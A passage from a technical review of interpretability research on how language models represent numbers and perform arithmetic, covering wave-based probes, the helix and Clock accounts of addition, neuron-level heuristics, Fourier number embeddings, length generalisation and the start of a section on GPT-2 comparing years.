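Here x is the embedding, and the learned matrix W_in compresses it to 100 values. S is a fixed table of the values of sine and cosine waves of many periods at each number from 0 to 999. A second learned matrix, W_out, combines these values into a 100-value template for each number. The probe takes the dot product of the compressed embedding with each template and chooses the number with the highest result. Because the waves continue through numbers missing from training, the probe has templates for those numbers too.

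The researchers compared this probe with three others. One predicted the number directly, another predicted its logarithm, and the third built its templates from binary digits instead of waves. They tested Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The wave probe consistently did best and was close to perfect for nearly all the models. This is strong evidence that the models represent numbers with waves, since none of the test numbers were in the probe's training data.

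OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its number embeddings showed little regularity and the wave probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore doesn't require clean waves in the input embeddings. The model may construct them in later layers or use something else.

Kadlčík and colleagues then asked whether models make more mistakes with numbers that the probe misreads. The share of addition errors that involved such a number ranged from about 1% in Llama 3 3B to 41% in OLMo 2 13B. These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often misread numbers occur in the problems. This can be worked out for Llama 3 1B, where the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The additions used numbers from 1 to 499, so only 4 could appear in them. It occurred in about 0.4% of the additions but 4.6% of the errors, more than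 ten times as often. In subtraction, the misread numbers occurred in about 0.6% of problems and 0.4% of errors, so they were not overrepresented among the errors.

The researchers also adjusted each of the four embeddings until the probe decoded it correctly. Llama's error rate then fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving these numbers, and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. The experiment is small, but it tests cause and effect more directly than the error counts do.

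### The same waves across models, layers and texts

Much of the same team extended the work to hidden states and ordinary text in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2026), earlier titled *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers*.

The team first compared the input embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For each pair of models, it measured how well the distances between number vectors in one matched those in the other. Numbers always matched better than 1,000 random word pieces did, although some models, especially in the Phi family, resembled the others less. The researchers also ranked the frequencies in each model by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, which makes the result look somewhat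 stronger than it is, but random word pieces showed no such agreement.

For hidden states, they designed a stricter probe in which each compressed value has a single wave of its own:

score for number i = Σⱼ zⱼ · aⱼ sin(φⱼ + fⱼ i)

Here zⱼ is the j-th value of the compressed hidden state. The probe learns the height aⱼ, starting point φⱼ and frequency fⱼ of each wave. In the earlier probe, W_out could mix many waves in each value, so a good result was weaker evidence for any particular wave.

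The texts came from eight datasets with about 700,000 passages, including recipes, legal timelines, medical codes and word problems. Štefánik and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of six models and tested it on numbers that had not appeared in training. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases and below 80% mainly in the first and last layers. The digits in a medical code do not count anything, so a probe that recovers them has identified the number but has not shown that the model treats it as a quantity.

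In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes trained on ordinary passages also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary passages. This is a problem for many studies of number vectors, including Levy and Geva's, because they used bare numbers or short templates.

Probes also transferred between layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of the 1-billion-parameter Llama usually worked on the others, and probes trained on all layers but one came close to 100% accuracy on the missing layer, except at the two ends of the model. Štefánik and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that each layer adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. A number's original pattern can therefore survive to late layers whether or not the layers in between use it.

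The same kind of probe works for other ordered concepts. When trained on all the months but one, it identified the missing month in 11 of 12 cases, and it did the same for weekdays in 6 of 7. It failed only on the first item in each list, even when the researchers reversed the order, so they attribute the failures to how the probe handles zero.

Their most ambitious claim is that cleaner waves lead to more accurate arithmetic. They gave models prompts such as "The result of 12 times 34 is" and trained probes to read the correct answer from the hidden states. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes did much better on problems the model went on to solve. But the correct answer should be hard to decode from a hidden state that leads to a wrong one, however clean the waves are, so this comparison cannot settle whether cleaner waves improve accuracy.

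In a second experiment, the researchers tried to correct the model's errors. When the model had been wrong, they constructed a vector that the probe would decode as the correct answer and blended it into the hidden state. With the best blend for each layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. Later layers can evidently use the wave pattern. But because the blend supplied the correct answer, the experiment does not show that cleaner waves would have helped the model calculate it.

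A third test removed whole layers at which the decoded answer often changed from right to wrong. Removing one such layer from Llama 3.2 3B reduced errors in one of three attempts for multiplication and in all three for division. This test is fairer because it doesn't give the model the answer, but removing a layer changes much more than the waves.

### A spike without a readable digit

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that vectors can have a strong Fourier spike at period 10 even when no linear probe can read the last digit from them.

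Their theorem concerns residues, the remainders that numbers leave on division by T. For T = 10, the residue is the last digit. Sort the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 into ten groups by last digit, and calculate the average vector of each group. The between-class scatter measures how far these ten averages lie from the overall average. The within-class scatter measures how far individual vectors lie from the average of their own group. Fu and colleagues prove that

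Φ_T = N × between-class scatter

where Φ_T is the total power of all the waves that repeat every T numbers, such as the five waves in the worked example, and the scatter is an average squared distance. The power at these periods therefore depends only on the group averages.

If the power is zero, the ten averages are equal, and a probe that relies on differences between them can do no better than chance. Such a probe therefore needs a spike, but other linear probes could still succeed without one in unusual cases. For example, if all odd numbers were at 0 and the even numbers were split equally between −10 and 10, the odd and even averages would both be 0, but a cut at 5 would classify 75% of the numbers correctly.

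A spike at period 10 in the Fourier spectrum of number embeddings does not guarantee that a classifier can recover the last digit, because embeddings can vary far more among numbers with the same last digit than between the averages for different digits. Suppose each number's embedding has a single entry, equal to its last digit plus a random error with a typical size of 10. If 100 numbers share each last digit, the errors largely cancel in the averages, and the wave of period 10 has about 26 times the power of the background. But a number ending in 7 could easily have an entry of −3 or 17, so even the best classifier would identify the last digit only about 14% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

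The proof itself uses an entry with no randomness:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

The power at period 10 and its fractions depends only on A. If A is 1 and B is tiny, the numbers form ten tight clusters, one for each last digit, and a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. If A is 1 and B is 10, the entry is n itself, which gives an evenly spaced number line. A linear classifier can cut this line into at most ten stretches, each containing nearly equal numbers of every last digit, so its accuracy is at most 10.9%. The power is the same in both cases, although on the number line it would not form a peak above the power at neighbouring periods.

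Fu and colleagues found the same mismatch in trained models. They trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. One was a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Another was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. All the networks had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, and so did a simple count of how often each number appears in the text.

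They scored linear probes with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The researchers report the score as a percentage, where 0 is chance accuracy and 100 is perfect. A score of 85 for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

| Source of the number vectors | Odd or even (κ) | Last digit (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
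| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| Frequency in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundred times smaller along the direction that best separated the last digits. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the word counts. Writers probably use round numbers such as 50 more often than 49 or 51, and this alone would make the counts rise every ten numbers. An embedding that recorded only how common each number is would therefore have the spikes in its spectrum without identifying the last digit.

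This weakens any argument based on the spectrum alone, including the argument from models' agreement on their 63 strongest frequencies, because models trained on similar text would share these patterns anyway. It does not affect the main results of Kadlčík's and Štefánik's teams, whose probes identified exact numbers that were not in the probes' training data.

Fu and colleagues also ran their linear probes on eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Five of them show the range:

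| Model | Parameters | κ for T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 3 | T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

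The probes read the last digit almost perfectly in all eight models, so the LSTM's failure is not typical of the language models people use. DeepSeek-V3 is far larger than most models in this field, which suggests that the finding is not limited to small models.

The columns for 3 and 7 are more surprising because remainders after division by these numbers depend on all the digits together, whereas the last digit alone determines whether a number is even and its remainder after division by 5. A linear probe could not compute the remainders for 3 and 7 from separately stored digits, so the embeddings of some models, especially DeepSeek-V3, must contain repeating patterns beyond the decimal digits.

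### A coarse line and exact circles in one vector

A number line and digit circles can exist side by side because a model's vectors have thousands of entries. In a simplified version, five are enough:

(log n, cos 3.6°n, sin 3.6°n, cos 36°n, sin 36°n)

The first entry is a compressed number line. The next two form a circle that repeats every 100 numbers, and the last two form the circle for the units digit. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) fitted a similar combination of one linear component and several circles to three language models.

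None of these parts has to be very precise. Suppose the line locates 417 only to within 10%, and each angle is accurate to within 15 degrees:

| Part of the vector | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Line | Numbers from 376 to 458 |
| Circle of period 100 | Last two digits from 13 to 21 |
| Circle of period 10 | Last digit 7 |

The first two parts leave only the numbers from 413 to 421, and the third picks out 417. For 9,417, an error of 10% in either direction would cover almost 1,900 numbers, so the vector would need another circle, with a period of 1,000. A compressed line can therefore support exact numbers if there are enough circles to supply the digits it leaves uncertain.

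The distinction between lines and circles is not sharp. In layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, Levy and Geva found the numbers from 0 to 999 arranged in order around half a circle, with those below 100 on a separate half-circle at its edge. Because a half-circle does not close, 0 and 999 stay far apart, and position along it indicates size much as it does on a line.

The numbers researchers test affect which parts of such a vector they detect. In the five-entry vector, 100, 200, 300, 500 and 700 share a position on each circle and differ only along the line. A sample with many round numbers, like Cacioli's, therefore makes the circles hard to detect.

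The combination could also produce the errors that Levy and Geva observed. If the coarse part of the vector placed 417 near 517 while both circles were accurate, the model would answer 517, which is wrong by exactly 100.

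## Interventions that test how models add

A vector that combines a rough number line with circles for the digits contains enough information for exact addition. But a model might store numbers this way and still add them by another method. Researchers have altered these parts of the vectors during addition to test whether models use them.

### Patching and ablation

Each layer of a Transformer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. An MLP has thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in its input and adds a fixed vector to the MLP's output, in proportion to how strongly it responds. The layer adds these outputs to the existing hidden state:

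new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a logit for every token, a score that determines the token's probability. Because the hidden state is a sum, researchers can replace one term and leave the others unchanged.

Activation patching uses two runs. Suppose a model answers 52 to "17 + 35 =" and 56 to "21 + 35 =". Researchers save the hidden state at "17" in the first run and insert it at "21" in the second. If the answer changes from 56 to 52, the model uses the information in that hidden state. If nothing changes, later layers either don't use that state or have already received the number by another route. Repeating the test for each layer and component shows where in the model the number matters.

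Ablation removes a component's output instead of swapping it. Researchers set the output to zero or replace it with its average over many prompts. The average is usually safer, because later layers may never have received a zero there during training and could fail for that reason alone. Researchers can also swap or ablate only a few directions within a vector, as in Levy and Geva's digit flips, to test claims about lines or circles.

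### Approximate size and residues in GPT-2-XL

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used ablation to separate the rough and exact parts of addition. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, on sums of two numbers up to 260, in sentences such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then answered 99.7% of new problems correctly. In layers 20 to 30, its provisional answer was rarely right but often within 10 of the correct one.

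The researchers converted each component's output into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and the one in layer 45 raised those of numbers ending in 8. Most MLPs also favoured numbers close to 108. The researchers then split these logits into waves and divided the waves into two groups, those with periods longer than about 10 and the rest. The longer waves form broad peaks around the answer. The shorter ones, mainly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, peak at numbers that have the same remainder as the answer when divided by 2, 5 or 10. The table shows the model's accuracy after the researchers removed one group of waves.

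| Waves removed from | Long waves removed (%) | Short waves removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLPs only | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The resulting errors match the proposed roles of the waves. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. Without the short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its residues. The table supports the conclusion about size better than the one about residues, because it shows that the MLPs supply residues too. The model was still right 78% of the time when only attention lost its short waves, and accuracy fell to 27% only when the MLPs also lost theirs.

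Training a model on a single task may give it a method that ordinary models lack, and the evidence from models without this training was less direct. When shown four worked examples, GPT-J and Phi-2 made errors that were multiples of 10 in 93% and 73% of cases, respectively, and the outputs of their components had similar short-period waves.

Some models make errors as if one part of this process had failed, even without intervention. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, it still had the same parity as the correct digit 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. The model seems to have computed the rough size of the answer and the parity of the digit, but not the digit itself. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and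 absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, so it isn't a general feature of how models multiply.

### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed an exact formula for the vectors that models use in addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, without any extra training, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% of these right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 77.2%. Their formula describes the hidden state for a number a as

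h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The nine entries in brackets are the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the four periods. The researchers fitted the matrix C by regression, and it gives each entry its own direction in the hidden state. With one period, the formula would describe a helix, like a coiled spring, in which each number is a little further along and a little further round than the one before. With four, the numbers turn around four circles at different speeds while moving along a single line.

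Numbers are evenly spaced along this line. In GPT-J, the first principal component rose in a nearly straight line from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100, which suggests the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The Qwen models described earlier had a compressed, logarithmic line over almost the same range, so the spacing may depend on the model.

A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the helix, so the researchers patched in the fitted version of a hidden state in place of the real one. If the formula captures what the model uses, the fitted version should restore the answer almost as well as the real one. They compared it with three alternatives: the hidden state's first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The scores are how much each version raised the logit of the right answer in GPT-J, at its best layer.

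| Task | Real hidden state | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a odd or even | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

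For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real hidden state, compared with 73% for the principal components. Principal components capture whatever varies most, so the helix did better by picking out variation that matters to the answer. The line added little to the circles, which is unsurprising for numbers below 100 because the circle with period 100 already gives each one its own position.

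Two controls make the result for addition more convincing. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect on the answer, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit any ordering of the numbers. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state.

The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On division, it did no better than the polynomial, which has no repeating pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the models probably represent numbers with additional structure that the helix doesn't capture.

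### Adding by rotation

If numbers lie on circles, a model can add them by adding their angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name that other researchers had given to the same method in small networks trained on arithmetic with wraparound. They describe four steps in GPT-J:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
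3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 use this helix to raise the logit of the answer.

For 17 + 35, the angles in degrees are:

| Period | 17 | 35 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 | 360, or 0 | Even |
| 5 | 144 | 0 | 144 | Residue 2 |
| 10 | 252 | 180 | 432, or 72 | Last digit 2 |
| 100 | 61.2 | 126 | 187.2 | Last two digits 52 |

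The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1 from 7 + 5, because the angles with period 100 depend on both digits of each number. But 52 and 152 fall at the same point on every circle. For 67 + 85, the angles with period 100 are 241.2 and 306 degrees, which add up to 187.2 after subtracting a full turn, the same angle as for 52. The hundreds digit has to come from something else, such as the line.

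Copying both helices to the same place isn't enough to add the angles. With period 10, the points for 17 and 35 are (−0.31, −0.95) and (−1, 0). Their sum, (−1.31, −0.95), lies at 216 degrees, halfway between the two original angles, which would give a last digit of 6. Adding the angles requires multiplying coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Attention heads mostly copy and add vectors, so the MLPs have to do something equivalent to this multiplication. Consistent with this, 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and the MLPs had most of the direct influence on the answer.

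The main evidence for the algorithm comes from patching the last token. At some layers, a nine-term helix for the sum reproduced the effect of that token's hidden state better than 27 principal components did. The researchers also found a helix for the sum in Pythia and Llama, and took this as compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But this only shows that the models represent the sum as a helix, which they could have produced by some method other than rotation.

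### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models have no single method of addition. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, which include all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's model families. They used patching to find the components that matter for problems with one of the four basic operations, such as 226 − 68. When they kept these components in Llama 3 8B and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages, the logit of the correct answer kept 96% of its strength, on a scale where averaging every component gives 0.

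From layer 16 of 32, the answer was readable at the last token, and the important components were all MLPs. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to answer correctly. The researchers plotted how strongly each neuron responded to different pairs of numbers and found simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responded when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, particular last digits or numbers within a certain range. They call each pattern a heuristic and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics".

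For 226 − 68, if one neuron raises the logits of results from 150 to 180 and another raises those of results ending in 8, both would raise the logits of 158, 168 and 178. Other neurons would have to raise 158 above the other two. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit only slightly, but together they can make it the highest.

To test this, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. A partial drop fits the account, since the remaining heuristics should still help. They also chose neurons separately for each problem, using only the heuristics that its numbers should trigger. In Pythia, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, while switching off the same number of other important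 neurons reduced it much less.

The neurons' labels are less certain than their effects. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic, but the researchers had drawn up the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons, and a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a heuristic's pattern to count as a match. The heuristics also don't predict errors well. Problems the model got wrong triggered slightly more heuristic neurons than problems it got right, although the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower.

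In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons, then traced how the features influence one another on a single prompt. For 36 + 59, they found parallel paths. One path combines rough values of the two numbers into an estimate of about 92. Another contains a feature that represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and favours answers ending in 5. The correct answer, 95, is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

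The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which fits a bag of heuristics better than rotation. But the tracing was done on a substitute model, which may work differently from the original. The best substitute for a smaller test model gave the same most likely next token as that model only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also altered features in the original models, and the effects generally matched what they had traced. The method also takes as given which tokens each attention head draws on, so it can't explain why the model brings the two numbers together.

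The helix and the heuristics may partly describe the same neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark could model the input to individual neurons in GPT-J with helices. A neuron whose input rises and falls every ten numbers responds most to sums with certain last digits, so Nikankin's procedure could label it a last-digit heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves that Zhou's team found as part of a larger mechanism. The helix and heuristic accounts differ on whether one operation covers all sums or many neurons each cover some of them.

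### Adding months and weekdays

If a model has a general method of addition, it should use it even for problems that don't look like arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues tested this with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, even though it arranges the months in a circle and could move six steps around it.

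They located the relevant directions with distributed alignment search. This method trains a small set of directions so that swapping a hidden state's coordinates along them, and nothing else, changes the answer as predicted:

edited state = base state + R(Rᵀ donor state − Rᵀ base state)

The columns of R are the directions. If they pick out the first two entries of a three-entry vector, the intervention combines a base state of (1, 2, 7) and a donor state of (4, 5, 9) into (4, 5, 7). Because the directions are trained to change the answer, researchers have to test them on new pairs of prompts.

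For months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, the two inputs were available at the last token just before the MLP in layer 18, and the result appeared just after it. Swapping states between tasks gave the strongest evidence for a common method. When the researchers inserted the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Across the three calendar and clock tasks, such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in the best layers.

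In the opposite direction, inserting the state for "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14. States for sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though both stand for March, so the model can't have wrapped around to the start of the year by this point. It sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the vector leaves the hundreds digit unspecified because dates never require one.

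Feucht and colleagues then trained probes to find the waves that represent the results of ordinary sums, and used these probes to steer the model's answers on the other tasks. For "four months after March", changing the waves from those for 7 to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Steering worked for months, weekdays and hours with the same base-10 periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, even though a year has 12 months and a week has 7 days. It required strong amplification, which suggests that other parts of the vector also influence the answer.

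In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, calculated the sum in all four tasks. They formed groups, each of which worked on a wave of one period. This matches Nikankin's account in that a few specialised neurons calculate the sum, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's in that they use waves to do it. The circle of months didn't appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition, so a study that looked only for that circle would have misjudged how the model uses it.

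Many of the model's errors came after it had added correctly. When it answered a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", inserting the state into an addition problem still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. Ordinary addition shows a similar gap between what a model computes and what it writes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, probes on Gemma 2 2B read the hundreds digit of the correct sum over 90% of the time, although about half of the model's own answers in the data were wrong. Probes that compared this digit with the one the model was about to write could predict errors with over 90% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the swaps between months and sums because, as the researchers acknowledge, the probes may have finished a calculation that the model had only partly done.

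### Text, images and digits held in reserve

Waves matter much less in at least one newer model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that accepts both text and images. They gave it additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, as text or as pictures, such as 17 + 35 in text or 91 − 39 in a picture. Using distributed alignment search at layer 43 of 48, they found 22 directions for each of the four combinations of operation and format. When they swapped two problems' coordinates along these directions, the model gave the other problem's complete answer 69% to 86% of the time.

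They then ranked the directions by how closely they lined up with waves. In Gemma, the 11 most wave-like directions had only 23% of the effect of all 22. The other 11 had 7%, so most of the effect required both groups together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 most wave-like of 16 directions had 84% of the full effect. Steering the waves directly made the intended number the most likely answer 52% of the time in Llama but only about 5% of the time in Gemma. Gemma's hidden states do contain a clear circle for the last digit, which forms between layers 34 and 38, but changing it doesn't control the answer.

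The gap between 23% and 84% may overstate the difference between the models. The 11 directions are half of Gemma's set but more than two thirds of Llama's. Llama also writes these answers as one token, whereas Gemma writes each digit separately and has to get both right. If different directions control the two digits, splitting the set would hurt Gemma more, however it represents numbers. The steering results agree with the split results, but writing digits separately could have affected them too. Comparing two models that both write one digit at a time would help settle this.

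Juan and colleagues next asked whether Gemma represents a number in the same way when it comes from text and from a picture. They used the directions from one condition to swap answers in another and scored the result as

recovery = (borrowed − random) / (own − random)

Each term is the success rate with the named directions. Directions from the other operation in the same format gave an average recovery of 77%, while directions from the same operation in the other format gave only 53%.

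The directions differ between text and images, but the arrangement of the numbers is nearly the same. For example, changing an answer from 52 to 71 might move the hidden state by (2, 0) in text and by (0, 1.3) in images. Rotating the text change by 90 degrees and multiplying it by 0.65 gives the image change. If the same rotation and scale work for every pair of numbers, the two formats share one geometry. The researchers fitted a single rotation and scale in 22 dimensions and tested them on new problems. Rotation alone raised recovery from 53% to 72%, and adding the scale raised it to 91%. A linear map that could also stretch and skew the space reached only 96%, so rotation and scale account for most of the relationship. The fitted scale from text to images was about 0.65, so the same change in number moves the hidden state less in images than in text.

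This similarity could arise merely because all four conditions end in the same digits. To rule that out, Juan and colleagues split the 22 directions into nine that line up with the model's logits for the ten digits and 13 that have no direct effect on those logits. The nine control the digit the model is about to write, but the other 13 still identify the number. Using these 13, the researchers aligned two conditions and then matched a number left out of the alignment to its counterpart among 20 candidates 75.5% of the time. The rate was 38% with random sets of 13 directions and 5% by chance.

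The 13 directions store later digits until the model writes them. The researchers set the nine directions to one number and the 13 to another with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The model wrote the number in the 13 directions, here 57, in 69% of these tests and the number in the nine, here 52, in only 4%. The first digit was almost unaffected because both numbers shared it. When the numbers differed in both digits, such as 52 and 67, the model combined the first digit from the nine directions with the second digit from the 13, giving 57, about half the time. Gemma therefore works out the second digit before writing the first and retrieves it one step later. Ministral 3 14B behaved similarly.

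This seems to conflict with earlier probes on Gemma and Mistral, which found little information about the units digit of a three-digit sum before the model wrote the hundreds digit. Juan and colleagues used a newer model and answers of at most two digits, and either could explain the difference. Their result also doesn't extend to multiplication, where Gemma narrowed the answer to a few candidates and then selected one, and no small set of directions controlled the result as well.

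### Better codes for numbers

If models add with waves, supplying the waves from the start should help them learn. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on addition. The model reached only 54% accuracy when trained from random starting values. When they gave it number embeddings from an already trained model and kept those fixed, it learned much faster and reached 100% in all five runs.

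In *FoNE* (Fourier Number Embedding), Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) went on to build the waves into the embedding itself. FoNE turns each number into a single token, whatever its length. It uses one circle for each digit, and each circle takes up two entries of the vector. For 417, circles with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 encode 7, 17 and 417. On six-digit decimal addition, models with FoNE needed 1/64 as much training data as models with ordinary tokens to reach 99% accuracy.

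A model that learns addition faster may still not have learned a rule that works for numbers of any length. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, connect this problem to an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so the answers don't show which rule the person was following. Similarly, if a model is trained on sums of limited length, its answers to those sums don't show whether it learned addition or a rule that matches addition only up to that length.

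Barman and colleagues trained models on additions up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. They used number codes that were similar to FoNE but not identical, combining circles with a logarithmic measure of size. In some models, the code replaced the number's tokens, and a separate component with access to the aligned digits wrote the answer. In others, they added the code to the usual token embeddings and used extra training to make digits and carries readable from the hidden states. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct sums.

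| Model | Longest numbers in training | Method | Same lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 6 digits | Text only | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OPT 125M | 6 digits | Code replaces tokens | 100.0 | 59.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | Text only | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | Code added to tokens | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | Text only | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
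| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | Code added to tokens | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | Place labels | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | Text only | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | Code added to tokens | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The codes improved accuracy at every length, but none made addition reliable three or four digits beyond the training range. Labels that mark each digit's place, a method known as Abacus, did best at those lengths. They only help the model line up the digits and contain no information about how to add or carry. So for long numbers, lining up the digits may matter more than encoding each number precisely.

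Making the right information readable wasn't enough either. With the added code, a probe could read the last digit of the sum in Llama 3.2 1B 84.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% without it, but the model still failed on longer numbers. The probe used numbers below 1,000, while the failures involved numbers of 16 digits or more, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. By default, the code's longest circle repeats every trillion numbers, so it can't identify the leading digits of such long numbers. This repetition can't explain the failure of OPT, whose longest test numbers had only ten digits.

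The researchers also stated the rule in the prompt, asking larger models to add two numbers digit by digit and write down every step. Qwen3 32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers but 39 with 35-digit numbers, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82 to 0. Even with five digits, Qwen wrote the correct steps for only 24 of its 90 correct sums.

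## Comparing two numbers: what models encode and what they answer

Comparing two numbers takes less precision than adding them. A rough number line is enough unless the numbers are close together, and most models studied so far have at least that. Yet small models often choose the wrong number even when a probe can extract the right answer from their hidden states. To find the mechanism behind comparison, researchers first studied how models process sentences about years.

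### Completing a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the smallest, 12-layer version of GPT-2. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 make sense. The score was the total probability the model gave to later years minus the total it gave to the start year and earlier ones. GPT-2 scored 81.7%. If all its probability went to two-digit years, it put about 91% on later years and 9% on the rest.

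To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves everything else unchanged. They took the replacement signals from a run in which the war began in 1701. If a component carries the start year, replacing its signal should make the model favour years that are too early.

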